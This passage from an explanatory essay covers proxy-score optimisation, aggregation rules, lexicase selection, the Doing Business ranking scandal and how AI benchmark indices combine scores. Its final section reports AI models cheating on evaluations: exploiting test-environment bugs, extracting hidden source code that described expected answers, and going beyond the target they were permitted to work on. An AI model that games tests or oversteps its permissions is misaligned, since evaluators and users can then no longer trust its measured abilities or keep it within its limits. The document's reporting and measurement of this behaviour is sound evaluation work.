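4. A machine keeps changing the world to raise the score as far as possible.

In their example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the score because these are easier to measure.

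Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and none of them can fall below 0. If the machine raises the first two together at the expense of the others, this is what happens:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
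| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A short trial would look like a success, because the score and the total value rise together at first. After the second row, the score keeps rising while the total falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If any of an omitted attribute were left, the machine could give up a little more of it and use the freed resources for something in the score. Their main theorem adds a condition called *compactness*, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Compactness holds, for instance, if value and resource use both add up across attributes and each attribute brings less and less value for the resources it uses. If compactness holds and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, continued optimisation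 eventually pushes the total value below any given level, whichever attributes the designers leave out and whatever method the machine uses.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth says he thinks compactness is the wrong condition. Neth points out that the theorem doesn't show that value will fall in a given case, because the omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough. If all four of the website's attributes had started at 3, for a total of 12, the machine would still have driven diversity and well-being to 0, but the total would have risen to 14.1. Compactness also excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, although a score can do damage even when things can only get so bad.

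Neth proposes a different condition. Some omitted attribute must be above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today's. The website in the table meets this condition. With well-being at 0, its best possible total is 17.3, reached when the other three attributes are equal. It started at 18.8, so full optimisation must leave it worse off. The site that started at 12 doesn't meet the condition. Neth's condition is easier to check against a real case, though it also describes only where optimisation ends, not how soon the decline begins.

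Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work in their model. In one, the machine keeps the omitted attributes constant, so any gain in the score is a real gain. On the site that started with 3 of each attribute, such a machine could raise revenue and engagement to 6.4 each and the total to 18.8.

People can also keep revising the score. They include the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use, let the machine make a small change, and choose again. On the website, these are always the lowest attributes, so the designers would stop favouring revenue and engagement once all four reached 5. The proof assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. The score then includes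 the attributes that bring the most and the least value for their resources, and the machine leaves the others alone.

Neth objects that the designers would have to measure every attribute to apply this combined remedy, and they used a partial score because they couldn't measure them all. He suggests the cruder rule of stopping when things start getting worse and looking for a better score. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, and it would have stopped the website's machine near a total of 20. The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the first change may already be harmful.

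### A compromise that no weighted sum picks

Choosing by a score can go wrong even if the score includes every goal and nobody cheats. Suppose an engineer rates three designs from 0 to 1 on two goals, and they get (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). Neither of the first two *dominates* the third, meaning that neither is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Many customers would prefer the third design because it is the only one that works at all on both goals. But if the score is a weighted average, with weight *w* on the first goal and 1 − *w* on the second, the designs score *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. At least one of *w* and 1 − *w* is always 0.5 or more, so the third design never gets the highest score.

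A graph with the two goals as its axes shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The winner is the last design this line touches as it slides outwards. The third design lies just below the straight line between the other two, which passes through (0.5, 0.5), so at any slope the sliding line passes the third design before it passes at least one of the others. If the third design scored (0.55, 0.55), it would lie above the line between the other two and would win whenever *w* was between 0.45 and 0.55.

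Other formulas do find the compromise:

| Rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Weighted sum, 70% on the first goal | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Lower of the two values | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Sum of the square roots | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |

The engineer could also require a minimum score on the second goal, such as 0.4, and choose from the designs that meet it the one that scores highest on the first goal. None of these rules is right for every purpose. Ranking by the lower value or by the geometric mean, for example, would put a design that scores 0.01 on each goal above one that scores 1 and 0.

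Rejecting the compromise because it has a lower weighted sum is sometimes right. A company with one fast lorry and one cheap lorry can use each for half its deliveries and average 0.5 on both goals, which beats the compromise's 0.45. But a cyclist who wants a helmet that is both light and strong can't get one by alternating between a light helmet and a strong one. The cyclist can find the compromise in a report that lists all three designs, but a computer search that keeps only the design with the highest weighted sum discards it before anyone sees it.

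### Selecting on one test at a time

Researchers in evolutionary computing can measure what such a search loses by repeating it with a different selection rule. In *genetic programming*, a computer starts with random programs, picks some as parents, and alters and recombines them to produce the next generation. Most selection methods use a single fitness score, often a program's total error over all test cases, according to *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019). *Tournament selection*, for example, draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the lowest total error.

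*Lexicase selection*, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, never calculates a total. It picks each parent as follows:

1. Put all the programs in a pool and the test cases in a random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first test.
3. Repeat with the next test until one program remains. If the tests run out first, choose at random among those left.

Three programs with these errors show the difference:

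| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

B wins every tournament it enters. Lexicase selection picks A if test 1 or test 2 comes first and C if test 3 does, so it chooses A two times in three, C one time in three and B never. This makes sense if only a perfect program will do, because B passes no test and a child of A and C might pass all three. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, call a problem *uncompromising* if a solution must do as well as possible on every test, and they count many ordinary programming tasks as uncompromising.

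Helmuth and Spector's *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (2015) presented a set of such tasks, including counting syllables and calculating Scrabble scores. *PSB2* (2021), which introduced a second set, reports that the first runs of the PushGP system solved 22 of the original 29 problems, with an average of 23 successes in 100 runs. The best later results reached 25. These counts depend on the whole system, not just on how it selects parents. But *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) recounts that lexicase selection also did better than tournament selection in direct comparisons on problems from both sets. Lexicase selection's performance still depends on population size and the number of generations.

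The advantage is less clear in *symbolic regression*, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Errors can take any value, so a single formula nearly always has the lowest error on the first test, which ends the filtering. Researchers therefore use ε-lexicase selection, which keeps every formula whose error is within a tolerance, ε, of the best. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) says that selection on total error tends to do worse than selection on separate tests, because adding the errors discards information.

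In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) dispute that lexicase selection is necessary. They ran tournament and lexicase selection 30 times on each of several artificial problems and four real datasets, with 500 formulas evolving over 2,000 generations. Tournament selection was clearly worse on two of the three types of artificial problem. With *down-sampling*, where each generation is tested on only a tenth of the training cases and those cases change over time, tournament selection caught up with ε-lexicase and was much faster. On the largest dataset, which had 124 variables, tournament selection with deliberately varied samples had the lowest median error.

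Tournament selection with down-sampling still gives each formula one number, but the cases used to calculate it keep changing. A formula that is good at unusual cases therefore has a chance of being selected when those cases are sampled, which may be why the populations became more varied. Geiger and colleagues used only datasets with fewer than 250 rows, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

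Newer results favour lexicase selection in comparisons with different methods. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) finds ε-lexicase better than a dominance-based tournament on 13 datasets and worse on 5. It was also better than Pareto tournament selection on 10 and worse on 2, but took longer to train. Neither of the other methods was a down-sampled tournament on total error, so these results don't contradict those of Geiger and colleagues.

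Lexicase selection would also miss the engineer's compromise. With the two goals as tests, it picks (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which goal comes first. According to *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023), lexicase can select only candidates at the boundaries of the set of non-dominated candidates. Adding a tolerance, ε, can change this. If a design passes a test by scoring within 0.6 of the best score among all three designs, the compromise passes both tests and each of the others fails one. If the tolerance is instead measured from the best design still in the pool, the compromise and one other design survive, and one of them is chosen at random. The choice of ε can also make a substantial difference in practice, according to *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026).

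### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report scored and ranked countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Governments that wanted a higher rank could change their rules, and anyone with enough influence over the report could try to change the data.

Suppose a new shop needs 40 days for registration and then 60 days for a fire-safety certificate, and the ranking counts only the registration time. If the government moves clerks from the fire office to the registry, registration may take 10 days and the certificate 110. The country's score rises and its data are accurate, but a shop now opens after 120 days instead of 100. If somebody instead just changes the 40 to 10 in the database, the score rises by the same amount and a shop still opens after 100 days.

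Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) claims that reforms aimed at the ranking did serious harm because governments dismantled labour rights and social and environmental safeguards to attract investors. The institute is a campaign group that celebrated the ranking's end. Its claim is hard to test because nobody knows which reforms governments would have made without a ranking. A reform aimed at the score can also do good. If the registry's extra clerks had been idle before, for example, shops would open sooner without other work being neglected.

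The World Bank ended the report because of altered data, not because of harmful reforms. In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank then paused the next edition and began a series of reviews. On 16 September 2021, it announced that it was discontinuing *Doing Business* (World Bank, 2021), and its board released an independent investigation by the law firm WilmerHale the same day.

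The irregularities affected China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021). The 2018 edition originally ranked China 78th with a score of 65.3, about the same position as the year before. LatestLY's *World Bank to Discontinue Doing Business Report* says that top Bank officials pressed for China to rank higher. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) adds that the insiders who pressured the researchers were themselves under pressure from a national government.

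Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a smaller case of the same kind, in which a South Carolina teacher was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Some AI models cheat on tests too. Independent auditors can catch false data, but they would find none in the shop example after the government moved its clerks. To discourage that reform, the ranking would have had to include the days spent waiting for a fire certificate.

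## How well one score describes a trained model's abilities

A ranking of AI models depends on which tests people choose, just as much as a ranking of countries by how easy they make it to run a business depends on which rules people count. Nobody can simply read a trained model's abilities from its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so people test it on benchmarks. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

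A single benchmark is rarely useful for long. While it is hard, most models score near 0%. A few years or even months later, the best models score near 100%, which AI researchers call *saturation*. To compare models more broadly, companies and researchers combine many benchmarks in four main ways.

### Averages, weights, votes and fitted scales

The simplest way to combine a model's benchmark scores into one number is a plain average. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared models that anyone can download, averaged scores on six benchmarks.

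The testing company Artificial Analysis instead uses a weighted sum. Version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, from September 2026, gives a weight of 15% to AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, and 5% to AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine business tasks. A one-point gain on AA-Briefcase therefore offsets a three-point loss on AutomationBench-AA.

Websites such as LMArena use votes. Visitors see two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a comparison with probability

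1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The judges can also be AI models, as in GDPval-AA, another test of office work. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,818 on this test and Claude Opus 4.8 a rating of 1,638. A 180-point lead means winning about 74% of comparisons. Such ratings only compare contestants with each other, so Artificial Analysis fixed human performance at 1,000 as a reference point. Such ratings also can't represent circular results, like those of the bacteria that beat one another in a ring.

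The fourth way is to fit an ability scale, by finding the values for each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty that together best fit the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method.

### How much a strength can make up for a weakness

Suppose three tests cover writing, programming and memory. One model scores 90, 90 and 10, and another scores 63 on each. The table includes the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

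| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 10 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 24.5 |
| 63, 63, 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |

The uneven model scores slightly higher than the other model under the arithmetic mean, but almost 20 points lower under the geometric mean. Someone who wants help with short programs would still choose the uneven model, while someone who wants a model to run a project for weeks and remember what it did on the first day would choose the other.

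Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean as a measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a well-educated adult. A model with no long-term memory shouldn't get a high score for generality just because it knows a lot of facts. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages that includes all three columns of the table:

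M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

M_p is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. The even model still gets 63, but the uneven one gets about 43.5.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics and several kinds of memory. Fourati recalculated their totals:

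| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (arithmetic) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| *p* = 0 (geometric) | 0 | 16 |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic) | 0 | 0 |
| **Coherence measure** | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored 0 on storing long-term memories. Raising that score to 30 would add only three points to the arithmetic mean but lift the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

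GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, not 16, because its scores include a zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a positive floor, about a millionth of full marks, to keep the formula from breaking down. With a floor of 1%, the mean would be nearly 40. The coherence measure therefore avoids choosing one averaging rule but depends on the size of the floor, a choice few readers would notice.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is close to its scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of it got 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. If the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had included more easy puzzles, GPT-5 would have scored higher on it, but its coherence score would still be 24.

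### When the index changes and the models don't

If companies that publish an average keep the same tests, the best models bunch together near the top, but replacing these saturated tests makes new averages incomparable with old ones. The first 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's index replaced three saturated tests and kept seven, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. The company released four more versions between June and September.

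In June, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, from its index, and in early September it dropped GPQA Diamond, because the best models had saturated both. In version 4.2, it also doubled the weight of benchmarks with private questions or answers to 40%, to make it harder for AI companies to train their models for the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It had held back earlier changes to keep the index stable while companies were launching major models.

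The scores fell sharply:

| Model | Earlier score | Version 4.3 (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (August) | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (June) | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 (August) | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 (August) | 38 |

The first score comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which put Claude Opus 5 in first place on 6 August. The August scores for the last two models come from a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who compared the two models with a much smaller one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna in August and two points behind in September. A one-point lead is small, but a customer who chose the higher-ranked model would have chosen differently a month later.

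Comparing different models across versions of the index is even riskier. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, while its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 50 on the same version. Fable 5 had scored 60 on an earlier version in June, so comparing that score with Fable 5.1's 53 would make the newer model look worse.

Two models can also get the same total on the same version with different strengths. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53. Astra won by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works by typing commands into a computer, but Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and scientific programming. The total also leaves out the cost of running the tests, which averaged $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

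By November, version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index had replaced version 4.3. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists each model's total and its four category scores, with the version and date of every score. Mistral Large 4, for example, had a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not suit every use, but considers it the most useful overall comparison available.

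### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A fitted scale can cope with changing tests because it estimates how hard each one is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed its index with researchers at Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It uses one equation for every model and benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

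C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When C and D are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat where the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy and steep in between.

The equation makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose three models have these results on two benchmarks, both with a slope of 2:

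| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 12% |
| Z | not tested | 50% |

X's capability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and Z's equals the difficulty of the hard one. Y scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder than the easy one, and Z is two units more capable than X.

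Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The gap of 1.05 can be compared with other gaps, but saying that GPT-5 is 66% more capable would make no sense.

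The choice of benchmarks affects the weights in this method, even though nobody sets them directly. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. For example, if a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 2 and its score on another implies 3, the estimate is about 2.5. Splitting the first benchmark in two gives two scores that imply 2 and one that implies 3, so the estimate drops to about 2.33, although the model has answered the same questions.

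Fitting the scale to individual questions instead of benchmark totals would avoid this, but results for each question are often unavailable. The choice matters because Epoch keeps adding benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported seven additions to the index in July.

The equation also assumes that one number captures everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

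The remaining errors aren't only noise, because they follow a pattern that depends on which company made the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability score predicts. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

### How many numbers the scores need

Statisticians can look for such patterns with *principal component analysis*. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component in Epoch's data gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half of the variance. In human intelligence tests, *g* accounts for about the same share.

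The second component is only slightly stronger than one that random data would produce. It gives positive weights to benchmarks that involve long tasks on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the lowest was GPT-5, hence the name "Claudiness".

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested more specific ideas about how abilities fit together. They used the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and compared six structures:

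| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six related abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six related specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Misfit measures how far the correlations a structure implies are from the real ones, so lower is better. Prediction uses answers the researchers had set aside. It is the chance that the structure gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

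The last structure has the lowest misfit but predicts much worse than most of the others, probably because it is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth, in which every answer depends on a general ability and another specific to the benchmark. The structure with a single general ability does nearly as well, which helps to explain why an average works as well as it does.

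Hardy and colleagues also found that models with ten times as many parameters scored 1.05 units higher on the general ability and 0.52 higher on the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects. Their scores on the other five specific abilities differed by less than 0.15. Larger models therefore do better on a reasoning benchmark mostly because they have more general ability.

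Training can raise one specific ability and lower another. Models trained to follow instructions scored 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following, but 1.03 units lower on the ability specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. An average would show only the net effect. The loss is less certain than the gain because the MuSR estimate varied by about as much as its own size. The models may also have differed in other ways, so these figures don't prove that learning to follow instructions harms reasoning.

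Hardy and colleagues also write that the MuSR ability falls slightly as models grow, but the estimate in their table is a tiny, unreliable rise. Model size therefore probably makes little difference to this ability.

### What 1.7 dimensions means

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analysed the same leaderboard with a simpler measure, *effective dimensionality*. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of the variance that the principal components account for, then

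effective dimensionality = 1 / (q₁² + q₂² + …)

This measure equals 1 when one component has all the variance and 6 when six components have equal variance. It equals 1.7 for the averages of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks.

All six abilities can be present even when the effective dimensionality is about 1.7. The largest component accounts for 75.6% of the variance. If the other five shared the rest equally, each would have 4.9%, and the effective dimensionality would be 1/(0.756² + 5 × 0.049²), or about 1.7. Sha and Zhao's figure is therefore compatible with the general and specific abilities that Hardy and colleagues found.

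Some benchmarks duplicate each other. The rank correlation between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, is 0.96. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while leaving out IFEval changes it by 0.30. The plain average counts MMLU-Pro and BBH separately, so whatever they both measure gets twice the weight of IFEval.

Small dimensions matter most at the top of a ranking, where models have similar general ability. Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights and found a different leader in 38% of cases. Under at least one set, 23 models took first place. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general ability alone, the overall order changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% remained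 there.

Effective dimensionality also varies with a model's rank. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and analysed them in groups of 500. Effective dimensionality was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong ones and rose again to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that developers of the strongest models train them in more varied ways. A customer who compares those models only by average score therefore misses more of the differences between them than the figure of 1.7 implies.

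### Why the models may have more dimensions than the scores

Such analyses can find only abilities that the tests measure and that vary between models. If a school tests only arithmetic and algebra, its results can't show that some pupils sing well. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most of human intelligence, and that nobody knows whether AI models need the same ones. It also notes that earlier studies of language models disagreed. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, while Ilic (2023) found one.

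The correlation between two scores also depends on which models are included. In a subset of 188 models, most of them well known, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR. Across all 4,576 models it was about +0.5, largely because the full set covers a wider range of sizes and larger models do better on both. Within the subset, models that are better at mathematics tend to be worse at reasoning about stories. Sha and Zhao prove that if two scores have a correlation of *r*, no weighted sum of them with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + *r*)/2) with both. For *r* = −0.64, that limit is 0.42, so any average of the two describes at least one of them poorly.

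Progress over time, like model size, can make scores on different benchmarks correlate. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with medians of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* explains that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so these correlations may be weaker evidence for a general ability than they seem.

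For example, suppose that programming and vision scores are unrelated among models of the same age, and that each has a variance of 1. Both also improve over the years, and this shared trend adds a variance of 3 to each. The correlation across all the models is then 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, even though a buyer can't use a new model's programming score to predict how well it sees compared with other new models.

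Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general component. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. As with the rival accounts of *g*, benchmark scores look almost the same in both. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders don't know what the developers trained their models on.

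Comparing models with people reveals differences that are harder to see among models alone. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in benchmarks such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA, and many models do the opposite. Suppose a person scores 95% on the puzzles and 25% on GPQA, and a model scores 40% and 90%. If a single number measured ability, the one with the higher number should do better on both tests, so no two numbers can fit these results.

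Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replaced the single scale with four in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). They named the scales after the benchmarks that defined them: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks on a computer, and older question-and-answer tests. The four scales predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than one scale did.

But there may not be exactly four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the researchers had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Without these assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different scales. Even with them, four runs out of ten placed the groups of people differently. The results are good evidence that one scale is too few, but much weaker evidence about how many are needed.

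### What the single scale is good for

A general scale is still the most practical way to follow progress over several years. Few benchmarks are useful for both the best models of 2023 and those of 2026, because the old benchmarks have become too easy and the new ones would have been too hard for the 2023 models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

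They also found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they tried the same method on simulated data with steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time, so the result needs other evidence. Some comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found a similar acceleration in 2024 in the length of tasks that models can complete.

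METR measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues used these figures to test whether their scale could predict results on a different kind of test. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models METR had tested:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. For the models left out, the combined capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Like combined measures of financial risk, a combined score can therefore predict better than most of its components, because the quirks of each test partly cancel out.

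The scale can also predict results on specific benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve that shows the expected score at any level of capability. A model's index value and the curve together give an estimate of its score on a benchmark it hasn't been run on. A result far from the curve may indicate a specialised ability. For buyers with narrower needs, Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics.

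Predictions are least reliable for tasks unlike those in the benchmarks. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested 35 model versions on ordinary office tasks, such as extracting sales figures from databases. Rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and newer models from the Llama and Qwen families didn't always beat older ones. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, the company that created the test, and left out most of the leading commercial models, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

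## What a trained model's score leaves out

A company that wants to give office work to an AI model needs to know how capable the model is. It also needs to know whether the model follows the rules, what software it runs in, how it behaves on unfamiliar work and what happens when several copies work together. Most scores leave these things out, and a better score can add only some of them.

### Success by cheating

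METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. Such a curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

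To fit the curve, METR has to count every attempt as a success or a failure, and cheating makes this difficult. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

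| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at sixteen-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. The same results give a success rate of 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the researchers leave out the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. With *k* equal to 1, the corresponding time horizons are about 7, 16 and 37 hours.

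The right way to score attempts in which a model cheats depends on what someone wants to know. A manager who will rely on the finished software should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes only by exploiting the tests may not work. But that rule underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. It also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model gets a result by any means. Choosing between these rules requires deciding what to value, as does choosing how much income makes up for a year of life.

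The rule for counting cheating may also change a model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure would put it far ahead of both, but a fair comparison would have to count cheating the same way for all three models.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions. METR believes prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate describes a model's behavior in a particular test.

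Better statistics can improve the time horizon, but someone still has to decide which attempts succeeded, including how to count cheating. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

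It would help more if METR reported both the time horizon, with cheating counted as failure, and the share of attempts in which the model cheated. OpenAI already publishes a separate figure for one kind of misconduct. It tests how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI tested its own models, so the results need an outside check.

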